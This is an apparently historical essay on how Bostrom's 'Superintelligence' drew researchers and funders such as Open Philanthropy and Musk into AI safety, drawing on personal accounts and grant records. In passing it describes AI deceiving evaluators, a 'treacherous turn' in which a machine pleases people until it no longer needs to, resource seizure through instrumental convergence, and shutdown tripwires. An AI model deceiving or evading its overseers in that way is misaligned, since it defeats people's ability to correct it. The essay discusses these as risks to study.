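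Wentworth based this on occasional conversations, and quoting people who thought LessWrong posts were influential obviously helped the appeal. But he describes a different kind of persuasion from Bostrom's. Bostrom's readers in 2014 needed convincing that superintelligent machines could be dangerous at all, while some of these later entrants already accepted the danger but had left other people to deal with it.

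## Researchers' own accounts

People who describe how they came to AI safety often say they had already heard the argument from friends or online, and *Superintelligence* made them take it seriously. They seldom say the book introduced them to it. Some had already started related work when they read it, some finished it unconvinced, and some who became important in the field were not influenced by it. These few accounts give the order of events and the reasons people changed their minds, which the 2020 survey mostly recorded only as scores.

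### Readers who already knew the argument

Alex Turner, who later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives the clearest description of what the book added. In LessWrong comments, probably from late 2017 or 2018, he listed what he had read before it: Yudkowsky on extrapolated volition, *Wait But Why*, material on the intelligence explosion, and forum posts about malevolent genies. He already knew the argument, but *Superintelligence* convinced him that he personally had to do something about it. He thought much of the book's value came from having to consider the problem seriously for a long time.

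If he is right, the book's length and difficulty helped it work on him. Someone can spend weeks reading a 300-page philosophy book, compared with an hour on a blog post. But Turner would have understood why organisers later stopped giving it to beginners. He said that if someone had handed him the book a year earlier, he would probably have fixated on the words he didn't know. He found it hard to imagine anyone just picking it up and ending up where he had, though he admitted he might be generalising too much from himself. When his younger brother was about to start college, Turner gave him a custom-printed set of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

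He told the story again, at greater length, in *Swimming Upstream*, a post about moving his doctoral research to AI safety. He was a second-year student working on molecules when he saw an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. He had not yet read any results in AI safety. He opened "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper listing research problems, picked the one that interested him most, and had an idea after about twenty minutes. He then coded experiments to try to disprove the idea, and it held up.

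Soon afterwards he shared a taxi with Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, whose workshop he was attending, and told her how he was preparing for technical work on AI safety. She asked why, then, he was working on molecules. His adviser disagreed with him about the importance of AI safety, and leaving a paid research post could have ended his studies or put him in serious debt. But CHAI accepted him, he found a new adviser, and he switched.

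In this version, Turner credits nearly every change to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays, and does not mention *Superintelligence*. Bostrom appears only in a footnote, as co-author of a survey of AI researchers. Someone using this account to record what influenced Turner would list the essays, a workshop and one conversation, but would list the book if they had seen only the forum comments.

The two accounts are compatible. Turner writes in the longer one that he had come to terms with the problem only weeks before he applied to CHAI, and he may well have been reading Bostrom at the time. He explains why he wanted to act in the comments and how he managed it in the post. But his case shows that a single account can be incomplete even when it is detailed, honest and written soon after the events.

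*Superintelligence* took longer to influence a policy worker in London. On a walk with an effective altruism group in 2017, they heard from a DeepMind researcher that machines would soon be able to do anything a human could, but they didn't really believe it. After more conversations like that, they listened to the audiobook in the summer of 2018 while cycling around Richmond Park. It sounded like science fiction to them, and they were more worried about getting sunburnt than about AI.

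Within a few weeks the argument had begun to frighten them. At an event for people in policy, they said they couldn't see how anyone would set policy for such machines. A friend replied that experts expected very powerful AI to take at least another 40 years, which calmed them somewhat. By the spring of 2023 they were reviewing their career with AI risk in mind. That June they hosted an evening on AI governance with eight speakers and about 70 guests.

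In the five years in between, a pandemic had shown this reader how wrong confident colleagues could be about an unlikely disaster, and AI had improved rapidly. The book was therefore one cause among several. If a reviewer had asked in July 2018, the reader would have said that the book had left them mostly unmoved. Records from the time are usually better than memories, but one made then would have missed the book's later effect. The reader's account was written from memory years later, by someone who describes their memory as "so so".

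### A machine learning specialist who remained unsure

A data scientist in Finland ran the informal survey in which all three respondents named *Superintelligence*. The book had put her off. She described the whole process in 2022. She had a master's degree in computer science, focused on algorithms and machine learning, and had worked as an AI developer since 2018. She joined a university effective altruism group the same year, mostly to see her friends.

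In 2019 a philosophy student in the group asked her whether she had read *Superintelligence*. She borrowed it from the library, found it boring and soon gave up. Because people who worried about AI knew what was in the book and she didn't, she began telling others that she knew too little to have an opinion. She later saw this as an excuse, since she could have read more.

The philosophy student had also recommended Paul Christiano's papers, and a search led her to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper that gave Turner his first research idea. She thought it was a superficial list of good practice that industry would adopt anyway, and she took it for philosophy because she saw no mathematics in it. "Concrete Problems" assumes that its readers already care about the problem. That suited Turner, who wanted to work on it and was looking for somewhere to start, but she was still looking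 for a reason to care.

She then decided she was not talented enough for the field. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode seemed to confirm this, because she understood the guest to mean that AI safety needed people with doctorates from particular research groups. A computer science student she knew had heard the same episode and concluded that motivated people didn't need a doctorate.

By 2021 she was helping to run EA Finland, and one member told her that they took AI risk less seriously because she did. She felt she should find out whether she was misleading people, so she tried *Superintelligence* again and finished it. She told a group chat that some of it was so weird that she now took AI risk "way less seriously". She had thought of AI risk as an important problem that would be boring to solve, but after reading the book she thought it wasn't a real problem, though possible solutions could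 be fun to think about.

She complained mainly about one of Bostrom's more speculative suggestions, which was to give a machine good values by having it approximate those of AIs built by aliens elsewhere in a multiverse. She understood this to require simulating all of physics, but Bostrom described it as relatively easy to implement. Passages like this made it hard for her to trust the more sensible parts. She also noticed a proposal to use lie detectors to stop people building AI in secret, and thought she understood it only because she knew Bostrom's later work.

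A friend of hers, an algorithms researcher with no connection to effective altruism, also had trouble with the lie detectors. He had asked her for a reading list and read everything on it. He called *Superintelligence* "a bit nuts". He thought Stuart Russell, whose *Human Compatible* was also on the list, was clearly not a madman, but he decided to stay out of "this AI business". He is the only person in these accounts who might have first learned about the subject from Bostrom's book.

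She did credit Bostrom with explaining why the obvious solutions fail. Like Turner, she thought readers needed preparation for the book, and she was glad she hadn't finished it in 2019, when much of it would have been too difficult for her. She preferred *Human Compatible* because Russell connected the danger to existing systems, such as those that recommend videos or articles. Russell's book persuaded her that people could study the problem meaningfully, though she still thought it was far from anything she could use at work.

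The designer of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the introductory course she took next, replied to her account that they had found neither book very persuasive either. According to a follow-up comment in the same exchange, *Superintelligence* had too little machine learning in it to support such large claims, though Bostrom explained orthogonality and instrumental convergence reasonably well, and many sceptics got stuck on those ideas.

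Her criticism also improved the course, even though the book had pushed her away from AI safety. She had objected to a passage in the readings about AI systems "deceiving" people, because in the example the human evaluators had misjudged what they saw. The designer rewrote the passage, which hundreds of newcomers would read, to separate deliberate deception from behaviour that happens to mislead.

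### What the convinced readers told her

Before the course, she had spent a long time reading links from friends who were sure the next article would persuade her. Eventually she asked them what they had read before they became convinced. The most common answer was that they had always known AI risk was important, which was why they had started reading about it.

These people read *Superintelligence* because they were already interested in the subject. They could sincerely recommend it as an excellent case for worrying about AI even if it hadn't changed their minds. They may also have forgotten a time when they were less sure, and they all came from one circle of friends. But their answer suggests asking anyone who praises the book what they believed before they read it.

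During the course, she wrote to five people for an informal survey, and four replied. The three she counted had first heard of AI safety from sources such as 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, but all credited *Superintelligence*. This surprised her, and she wondered whether the book might be a good introduction after all.

When the fourth person commented on her published account to correct it, she explained that she had left them out because she believed they had become interested in safety before machine learning. She hadn't known that they had already studied a little AI at university.

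She had a sound reason for leaving them out, since she wanted to know what convinced people with a technical background, but the result depended on that choice. She later reckoned that including them could even have made the score four out of four, if the book had influenced them.

A reader who saw only "all three" would not know that a fourth person had replied, or see the respondents' exact words. Someone repeating the result could easily leave out that it covered only people with earlier machine learning experience, making it sound like a finding about AI safety researchers in general. She made none of these mistakes herself, and called her sample very anecdotal. The correction came only because the fourth person happened to read her account and remember her message.

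The fourth person had read *Superintelligence*, liked it and gone into AI safety, but didn't mention it when asked what had drawn them to the field. They would appear on a list of people in the field who admire the book, and a careless reader of that list would assume the book had brought them in.

### Two readers who later took senior posts

Miles Brundage and Ian Hogarth both wrote about *Superintelligence* before they became influential in AI policy, so their later careers could not have affected what they wrote. Brundage was at Arizona State University, studying how societies can guide new technologies during their development, a field called responsible innovation. A journal received the first version of his review on 4 September 2014, the day after the American edition came out. He revised it the following July, after Gates and Musk had recommended the book, so the published text is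 not purely a first impression.

Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, judged that Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people could go on ignoring the risks, but he accepted much less of the rest of the book. He thought the possibility of a rapid takeoff deserved serious research but that Bostrom had hardly settled the question. He cited Robin Hanson's objection that intelligence is just a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so no single project could improve it in one place and leave the world behind. He was also unsure that controlling superintelligence was necessarily the essential task of the age.

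Brundage criticized the chapters on society most sharply, finding them lucid but abstract. Bostrom wanted competing AI projects to collaborate but had not suggested how to get companies in a market to invest in one another, or how to make engineers more conscious of safety. Brundage also argued that AI already affected billions of people, so democratic control of it might matter whether or not superintelligence arrived.

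He later worked on similar questions at Bostrom's institute and OpenAI. The gap he saw in the book may have led him to get more involved. His review doesn't show whether it did, because he wrote about what other researchers should do and never mentioned changing his own plans. He already had a chapter on AI and responsible innovation in press, so he was probably heading towards AI policy anyway. The book more plausibly affected which problems he worked on and with whom.

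Hogarth, who later chaired the British government's AI safety body, finished the book on a flight to the United States and posted his notes in case friends were interested. He found Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion convincing. He was already familiar with arguments about how the technology industry concentrates power, and he compared them to the idea of one project pulling ahead of all others. He was also amused by the example of a machine that makes 1,000 paperclips and then takes over the known universe's resources to check that it hasn't made only 999.

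Hogarth's notes on testing now look the most significant. Bostrom describes a group of machines with safe values that build a successor only slightly more intelligent than themselves, so that they can check its values before anyone continues. Hogarth called it "terrifying" that the winner of a race between companies or countries was unlikely to be so careful, and thought "move fast and break things" was a bad motto for anything so powerful.

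He ended by calling the book very stimulating and recommending it, but nothing in the notes suggests that he meant to work on the problem. They do show that he knew the argument and found much of it persuasive before he was in a position to act on it. Only a later statement from him could show whether it affected his decision to take the post.

### People who came by other routes

David Krueger's account is particularly useful for judging the book's wider effect because his own career began without it. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger (2026) writes that he believes he was the second person to go into AI largely because he feared human extinction. At college in 2007, an admirer of Kurzweil convinced him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in history, but he thought it was probably at least a century away. In late 2012 he watched an online course on neural networks by Geoffrey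 Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. His estimate fell to a couple of decades in an afternoon, and he decided to join a deep learning research group.

Krueger started a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013. He expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry about AI, or would look forward to machines replacing people, or wouldn't have thought about it. Most hadn't thought about it. One evening over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI, and everyone looked at Krueger as though he were crazy when he said that it would probably eat the Earth.

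Krueger says the conversation about AI safety really got going after *Superintelligence* came out. He recalls that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they took to be ignorant speculation in the press, and that they engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, went on Canadian radio to play down the danger. Bengio then shared the recording with his research group, along with an article criticising an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The exchange ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

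Besides bringing readers in, the book led people who disliked its argument to discuss it with colleagues, some of whom may never have opened it. Krueger thinks these discussions would otherwise not have happened for a long time. He had seen the lab before and after, and he notes that Stuart Russell's public warnings from around the same period got less attention. But FLI's letter also helped start the thread, so Krueger may give the book slightly too much credit.

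The argument Krueger remembers most vividly is Bengio's remark that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent, which he offers as an example of how poor the objections were. Brundage's review quotes Bengio making the same comparison in a magazine in January 2015, so Krueger remembers the comparison correctly. But Bengio's point in the magazine was that problems might become exponentially harder as they grow, so that both brains and computers eventually reach a limit, and he gave whales and elephants as a possible illustration. This is a reasonable objection to Bostrom's claim that AI would be easy to improve. Either Bengio explained it badly in the lab, or Krueger remembers the comparison but not the argument it was meant to illustrate.

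Bengio is now one of the best-known advocates of reducing the risk, but his taking part in the 2015 argument does not mean the book recruited him. Krueger saw established researchers change much later, in 2021 and especially 2022, when professors who had been in AI as long as he had began asking him what they should do about extinction. Language models had become capable enough to worry them. Bostrom had got some of these researchers to argue about the problem years before, which may have helped them recognise it sooner, though Krueger's account does not show this.

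Other people entered the field before the book came out. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* answers the common accusation that its title denies by listing events that go back to 2008. It was written by someone who had been near the center of the field since at least 2009 and who, like Krueger, could have read *Superintelligence* only as a colleague or critic.

Later, the technology itself drew people in. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, Gabriel Alfour, who ran a French cryptocurrency consultancy, had long expected AI to speed up technological progress. He became worried about catastrophe after using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He studied AI and got to know Connor Leahy through EleutherAI, an online research community. The two of them started the AI safety company Conjecture in 2022.

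Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* has a similar story about a doctoral student named Pope, who had wanted to be an astrophysicist. By the time he finished his physics and mathematics degree in 2019, he thought AI would soon be a substantial force in the world and that people were on a path that would end badly. He began graduate work that autumn and studied alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to understand human values and act on them.

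Neither man mentions Bostrom in these accounts, but that is only weak evidence that Bostrom played no part. A podcast biography and a university profile have room for one turning point, and a conversation with a machine makes a better story than a reading list. A mathematician who commented on *Swimming Upstream* described no turning point. They had taken a few years to realise that they should perhaps do something other than prove theorems, and were about to start a summer internship at MIRI.

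### What a personal account can establish

Turner's comments are good evidence that *Superintelligence* moved him from knowing about AI risk to wanting to work on it. He described the change within a few months of it happening, explained what the book had added to his earlier reading, and then took a large professional risk to act on it.

It is hard to tell how often this happened, because people choose whether to tell their stories. The Finnish data scientist feared that readers would be angry with her for admitting she had disliked the book, and that nobody would want to work with her if she later joined the field. She had also noticed that in discussions about AI safety she acted more convinced than she was, using the right slang and referring to the right texts. Someone with the same fears and less candour would have kept quiet. Converts have no such reason for silence, so disappointed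 readers are probably much more common than their accounts suggest.

Turner also cannot say what he would have done without the book. He had read several shorter pieces without acting on them, which is some evidence that *Superintelligence* contributed something they lacked. But it was also the latest thing he had read on the subject, and people tend to credit whatever they read just before they changed. In the same period he had finished the Sequences, and he wrote that his greatest fear, apart from the end of the world, was achieving nothing compared with his potential. Another long and serious treatment of the problem might have had the same effect. The only counterfactual he offered was that the book would probably have failed to move him a year earlier.

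## Funders' accounts

*Superintelligence* helped persuade at least one large funder, Open Philanthropy, to fund AI safety work. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, already knew the argument, and he credited the book mainly because of how other people reacted to it. Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and gave $10 million for AI safety research the following January, but he cited AI researchers as his reason. Jaan Tallinn had supported the field for years before the book came out.

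### Karnofsky's doubts

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and heard about the danger of AI that year from people who later became part of effective altruism. He accepted that a very powerful AI might not have goals that suited people. But he felt unqualified to judge the ideas of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, so he looked at who else endorsed them. Almost nobody with relevant expertise did, and he guessed that the experts had strong objections and weren't bothering to explain them. In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still didn't think MIRI was a good use of a donor's money.

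In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that MIRI's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and poorly argued, and that the work might make a catastrophe more likely. One of his main objections was that MIRI assumed future AI systems would be agents, which act on their own goals. He thought they could instead be tools, which work out an answer and leave people to decide what to do with it. He and MIRI both rejected an argument he often heard from MIRI's supporters, that even a tiny chance of success made it the best charity.

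Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, read and commented on a draft of Karnofsky's complaints. Karnofsky reported that Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones MIRI had never clearly answered in writing. Chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, published two years later, discusses tools and agents, but Karnofsky does not say that it changed his mind.

### What changed his mind

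Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He learned that their colleagues had no particular objections to MIRI's concerns, but mostly ignored them or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that he was still questioning MIRI's staff that October about who did what.

In January 2014 Karnofsky's team began a short investigation of AI risk. According to GiveWell, the team already knew the arguments and wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with them. Its interviews included one in April with Tom Dietterich, an AI professor at Oregon State University. In June Karnofsky wrote that researchers were probably neglecting a problem that action might help with, and that if so he hoped to make it a priority. Superintelligence went on sale the next month.

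In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long personal account from 2016, Holden Karnofsky calls the book's publication and the reaction to it his "most dramatic update" on whether the experts had good objections. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, though more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, the AI textbook author, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found none of the criticisms he read compelling, and saw no AI researcher use his own distinction between tools and agents. Friends in machine learning gave him the impression that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

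He reasoned that such a prominent book should have prompted the experts to give a decisive answer if they had one. This is sensible, though busy researchers might not have bothered to write a careful reply to a philosopher. Part of the reaction also had little to do with the published book, since Russell was already discussing Bostrom's paperclip argument with GiveWell in February 2014, before the book was published.

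Alex Turner valued the book for making him think about the problem for a long time, but Karnofsky had already known the argument for seven years and only skimmed the book. Karnofsky needed evidence that qualified people took the argument seriously, and Bostrom could provide that only by being widely read.

His team paused its investigation when it learned that FLI was planning a conference on the same subject. Two people represented Open Philanthropy at the conference, which was held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. That March, Open Philanthropy called the conference a "major update". An open letter that followed it had convinced the organisation that a wide variety of experts saw real risks and thought research on them worthwhile.

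The March post covers the period since June 2014, the month before the book came out, but mentions the book only as a source of arguments the team had wanted to ask computer scientists about. Karnofsky singled out the book's reception more than a year later. His shorter public summary in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) lists the reception, reports from the conference and his growing knowledge of the AI community without ranking them.

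Both accounts could be right, since the March post was about where an organisation should give money and Karnofsky's was about his own beliefs. He recalls that the conference "solidified" the idea that he had been wrong, which suggests that the book's reception had already made him doubt his old view. But the earlier record is a good reason not to give the book most of the credit.

He names several other causes. Growing excitement about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, made agents look easier to build than he had assumed. MIRI had become better organised. He had also come to think more highly of effective altruists, and he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI. He thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part.

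### Open Philanthropy's first grants

By early 2015 the book had helped to convince Karnofsky that the risk was real, but he wasn't sure the field needed his money. The book's reception, the open letter and Musk's gift might have won the field so much support that it was no longer neglected. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy ranked AI below biosecurity, in a second group of priorities that also included solar storms.

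Open Philanthropy spent the rest of 2015 investigating further. Beckstead interviewed Bostrom in May (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015*, 2015). Open Philanthropy then recommended $1,186,000 for the research grants FLI was making with Musk's money. It also hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field, and Karnofsky came to expect powerful AI much sooner than he had before.

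In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), GiveWell co-founder Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. In a second post, he estimated at least a 10% chance that AI as important as the industrial revolution would be developed within 20 years. He argued that too few people were working on the risks and that some technical problems were ready to study. He cited *Superintelligence* as an example of existing work on strategy. Musk was by then focused on OpenAI, a new AI research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size.

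He particularly wanted more people with technical training to think about the risks. Dewey joined Open Philanthropy to work on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Beckstead planned to spend significant time on it. By September 2016 Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to the cause, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. About $5.5 million of that was for CHAI, Russell's research group at Berkeley.

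### Musk's $10 million

On 3 August 2014, a month after British publication, Musk wrote on Twitter that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, reported for ABC News the next day that Musk made the comments after reading the book. Musk was already interested in AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*, he had invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build human-level AI, though the investment alone does not show that he was worried about AI.

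In October 2014, Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" (socalTECH, *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies*, 2015). He attended the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, and his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute became public on the 15th of that month.

Musk explained his $10M donation by pointing to the open letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He added that he agreed with them. Siegel's (2015) report of the announcement, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, does not mention Bostrom's book. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Musk advised, also linked the gift to the conference, which it had helped organise (CSER, 2015).

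Max Tegmark, FLI's president, later accepted the same explanation. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, the interviewer said that the conference had resulted in Musk's gift, and Tegmark answered "Yes" before turning to FLI's wider aims. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*, Tegmark wrote in the book that the announcement of the gift was the climax of the conference.

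The case that the book influenced the gift therefore rests on the order of events. Musk read the book, warned the public about AI twice in three months, and gave the money three months after that. His silence about Bostrom in January is weak evidence against the book's influence, because someone launching a programme for AI researchers would naturally quote AI researchers, many of whom disliked the publicity around the book. It may well be that the book made Musk more worried and the conference gave him something to fund. But he might have gone to Puerto Rico and made the gift even if he hadn't read Bostrom.

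### Tallinn and the conference

Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, became a supporter of AI safety without the book. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), three years before *Superintelligence* came out, he defended MIRI to Karnofsky. He quoted a Google developer who had told AI builders to listen to Yudkowsky even if it annoyed them, and said MIRI's Singularity Summit was useful for spreading these ideas. He also wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began behaving unexpectedly. Bostrom covered tripwires in the book's ninth chapter.

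Tallinn later gave seed money to the Cambridge centre, and Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* article lists him as a founder of FLI. His case shows that MIRI could convince at least one wealthy donor of the argument. Karnofsky heard much the same argument at about the same time and was not convinced. A clearer book was therefore more likely to affect donors like Karnofsky, who wanted experts to endorse the argument first.

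Tallinn, who had supported the cause for years, also paid for FLI's Puerto Rico conference. FLI was about four months old when the book came out. A similar conference could therefore have happened without the book. Both Musk and Open Philanthropy credited the conference at the time, which makes it a strong rival to the book as an explanation for the 2015 money.

The book may still have made the conference more successful. Much of the conference's influence came from the researchers who attended and signed the letter, and six months of publicity about Bostrom's argument may have made them readier to discuss it. This is plausible, since David Krueger recalls that people in the Montreal laboratory began arguing about AI risk because of the press coverage. Tegmark wanted the participants to move "from worrying to working", meaning they should stop debating how worried to be and agree on research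 projects. Bostrom had given readers many reasons to worry, but far fewer projects that a funder could pay a computer scientist to work on the following year.

### How grants could multiply the book's effect

In 2014 FHI had more good applicants than it could afford to hire, so a grant could help with hiring much more than persuading more readers could.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the field has three open jobs, and that five qualified people would apply without the book and ten with it. Three people enter the field either way, so the book adds nobody. If grants raise the number of jobs to ten, five people enter without the book and ten with it, so the book adds five. If the donors would not have given the money without the book, the book adds seven, because there would have been only three jobs without it.

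Some of the grants went to organisations that readers of the book might want to join. FHI and the Cambridge centre received a joint grant of £1 million from the FLI programme. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the grant would make FHI the world's largest research institute working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people. Open Philanthropy's money helped to establish CHAI, which later took Turner as an intern. It is unclear whether that money paid for his internship, but he needed an organisation to join.

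According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), Open Philanthropy contributed about a sixth of the $7 million that FLI planned to award. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme in 2017, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grant recipients had organised or attended. In its review, Open Philanthropy also credited the programme with prompting AI researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they could do about safety.

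The programme probably created far fewer new posts than these totals suggest. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism that would probably have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned that some researchers would call their existing work AI safety without changing it.

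Without Open Philanthropy's money, about eight of the 37 projects that FLI funded would not have received grants, though FLI might have kept some of them by giving less to others. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel as Open Philanthropy's adviser. He argued for 11 proposals that seemed likely to fail in the first round. Ten passed, and four eventually received grants.

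A researcher who entered the field on one of these grants might never have read *Superintelligence*. If asked what brought them in, they would name the grant or their supervisor. If the book influenced Musk's or Karnofsky's decision, it also helped bring them into the field, but they would have no way of knowing that.

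## Which assumptions newcomers took from the book

Some people entered AI safety believing the scenario that gets the most space in *Superintelligence*, in which one machine suddenly outstrips everyone and pursues a goal that nobody can change. Ben Garfinkel, an FHI researcher, says he got this belief from the book and that it was his main reason for taking up the subject. Few others have said as clearly what they believed when they entered the field, and many could have got the same ideas from Yudkowsky. By 2020 Garfinkel and a good number of others had come to doubt the scenario, though he still thought the field worth working in.

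### One reader's belief

Garfinkel studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, graduating in 2016, and later joined FHI's AI governance group. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that reading *Superintelligence* was "the first thing that got me into the area". He had found the argument about a single agent causing havoc quite convincing.

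Howie Lempel asked Garfinkel how much less weight he gave the argument than about 18 months earlier. Garfinkel guessed that his estimate of the chance of an existential accident with AI had fallen roughly tenfold, though he gave no percentages. He had become more concerned about other long-run effects of AI, but not enough to make up for the drop.

Garfinkel's first objection was to the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI changes the world rather little until, over a day or a month, somebody builds a system about as capable as a person at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought AI might instead overtake people at one task after another. By the time one system could do everything a person can, there would already be many systems far better than people at most tasks, and people would probably have seen smaller failures and started to deal with them.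 He treated the speed of any takeoff beyond human level as a separate question.

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, also doubted the book's picture of goals. In Bostrom's examples, a programmer gives a simple goal to a machine that is already very capable. Garfinkel pointed out that in machine learning, researchers usually set up the feedback first, and the system becomes capable by learning from it. Systems had learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can state exactly how to do either, so he saw no clear reason why they couldn't learn human preferences. This is a good reply to the worry that a hurried programmer would install a crude goal, but a weaker one to the treacherous turn, because a machine could learn exactly what people want and use that knowledge to please them until it no longer needed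 to.

The third objection concerned instrumental convergence. Garfinkel said that even if most possible goals would lead a machine to seize resources, this is a poor guide to what people will build. Most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open, but engineers don't make them that way. The comparison works only if engineers can tell a safe design from a dangerous one before they use it, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether they could do that with an advanced AI.

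Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that even at the time he was uneasy about the book's deliberately silly thought experiments and its lack of any realistic picture of the danger. But most critics offered general reasons for doubt, such as that engineers usually fix safety problems, without showing where Bostrom's argument failed, so he set their objections aside. The assumptions he later came to question were mostly in the background of the argument, where even a careful reader could miss them.

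### From a single agent to a research problem

If one machine will abruptly come to dominate the world and keep whatever goal it has, that goal decides the future, so the most useful thing anyone can do is work out in advance how to give it the right one. The first system's goals matter much less if AI instead spreads through the economy over many generations of systems. A speaker in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a discussion of a 2020 report by the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, said that changing the first AI's goals would be "super influential" if there were a fast transition to a single system, but that it seemed a lot harder to affect the outcome predictably over many generations.

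The assumption makes a few people's work on one machine look decisive, so it supports a choice of career as well as a choice of problem. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding had the impression that some altruists moved rather quickly from the premise that AI will dominate the future to the conclusion that they should do technical research on fast takeoffs, though he did not claim that this was the most common view.

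Garfinkel took only the first of these steps. The single-agent argument persuaded him that AI could be one of the most important subjects to work on, but the problems he chose do not depend on that argument. He co-wrote a report on malicious uses of AI and studied whether new technologies favour attackers or defenders. He may have chosen these problems because he was not a technical researcher. The book affected his choice of field, but he has said nothing that connects it to his choice of problems.

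Better evidence about research problems comes from people who disagreed with the older approach. In Garfinkel's online discussion, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, one participant suggested that newer researchers favoured machine learning partly because they had been trained in it. Rohin Shah replied that this was wrong about him, Christiano and another researcher, Adam Gleave. Shah had been a doctoral student in programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed systems, and Christiano's doctorate was in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that all three had chosen machine learning because they thought it would have more impact and disagreed with MIRI's approach. The participant accepted the correction. Shah did not say which of MIRI's premises he rejected, so the assumption of a single agent with a fixed goal may have been only part of the disagreement.

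Christiano started from a different assumption, which led him to a different problem. He thought people might build human-level AI with roughly the methods they already had, and he expected a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky did. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field by a former OpenAI researcher, describes one of his main proposals, iterated amplification, which was to train systems to imitate people and then combine many of them into something more capable. Christiano argued that if imitating people is safe, the combination could be safe too. Nobody following this plan would have to write down a goal for a finished superintelligence. Christiano was already doing alignment research before Bostrom's book came out, so he did not need the book to learn which views he disagreed with.

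### How many people shared the belief

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) argued that the book's conclusion depends on a sudden jump in one system's abilities. Without the jump, one system would be less likely to dominate, and people would probably catch weaker systems trying to deceive them before a stronger one succeeded. He may slightly overstate this, because in Bostrom's own example a six-month lead is enough to win a year-long takeoff, but he is right about a takeoff that lasts decades.

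Adamczewski also wrote that it wasn't always clear which arguments motivated people in the field. Someone replied that many of those who worried about a sudden jump seemed to think it less than 50% likely, perhaps even very unlikely, but still worth preparing for. These people could base a career on Bostrom's scenario without expecting it to happen. A survey that asked only whether they thought the scenario probable would not show that it had helped bring them into the field.

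In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) counted at least six separate arguments, having been struck by their variety at a Future of Life Institute conference earlier that year. The first was the danger of machines that maximise an objective, which he regarded as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's main thesis. He thought safety researchers now talked less about self-improving machines, and that more of them expected a slow takeoff.

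Ngo offered three possible explanations for the shift in arguments. New people might have entered the field because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and developed their own. Some of the original proponents might have changed their minds. Or everyone might have misread the proponents, so that only the emphasis had changed. He doubted that any one of these accounted for most of the shift.

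Garfinkel clearly fits the first explanation. But Ngo named nobody, and he described himself as a newcomer with a very limited view of the field's history. An early contributor replied that many of the supposedly new arguments had been around from the start but hadn't been written up clearly. Ngo later revised his list, treating the first three arguments and part of the sixth as facets of one core argument, which he called the "second species" argument. The field had therefore moved less far from Bostrom's case than his list of six arguments made it seem.

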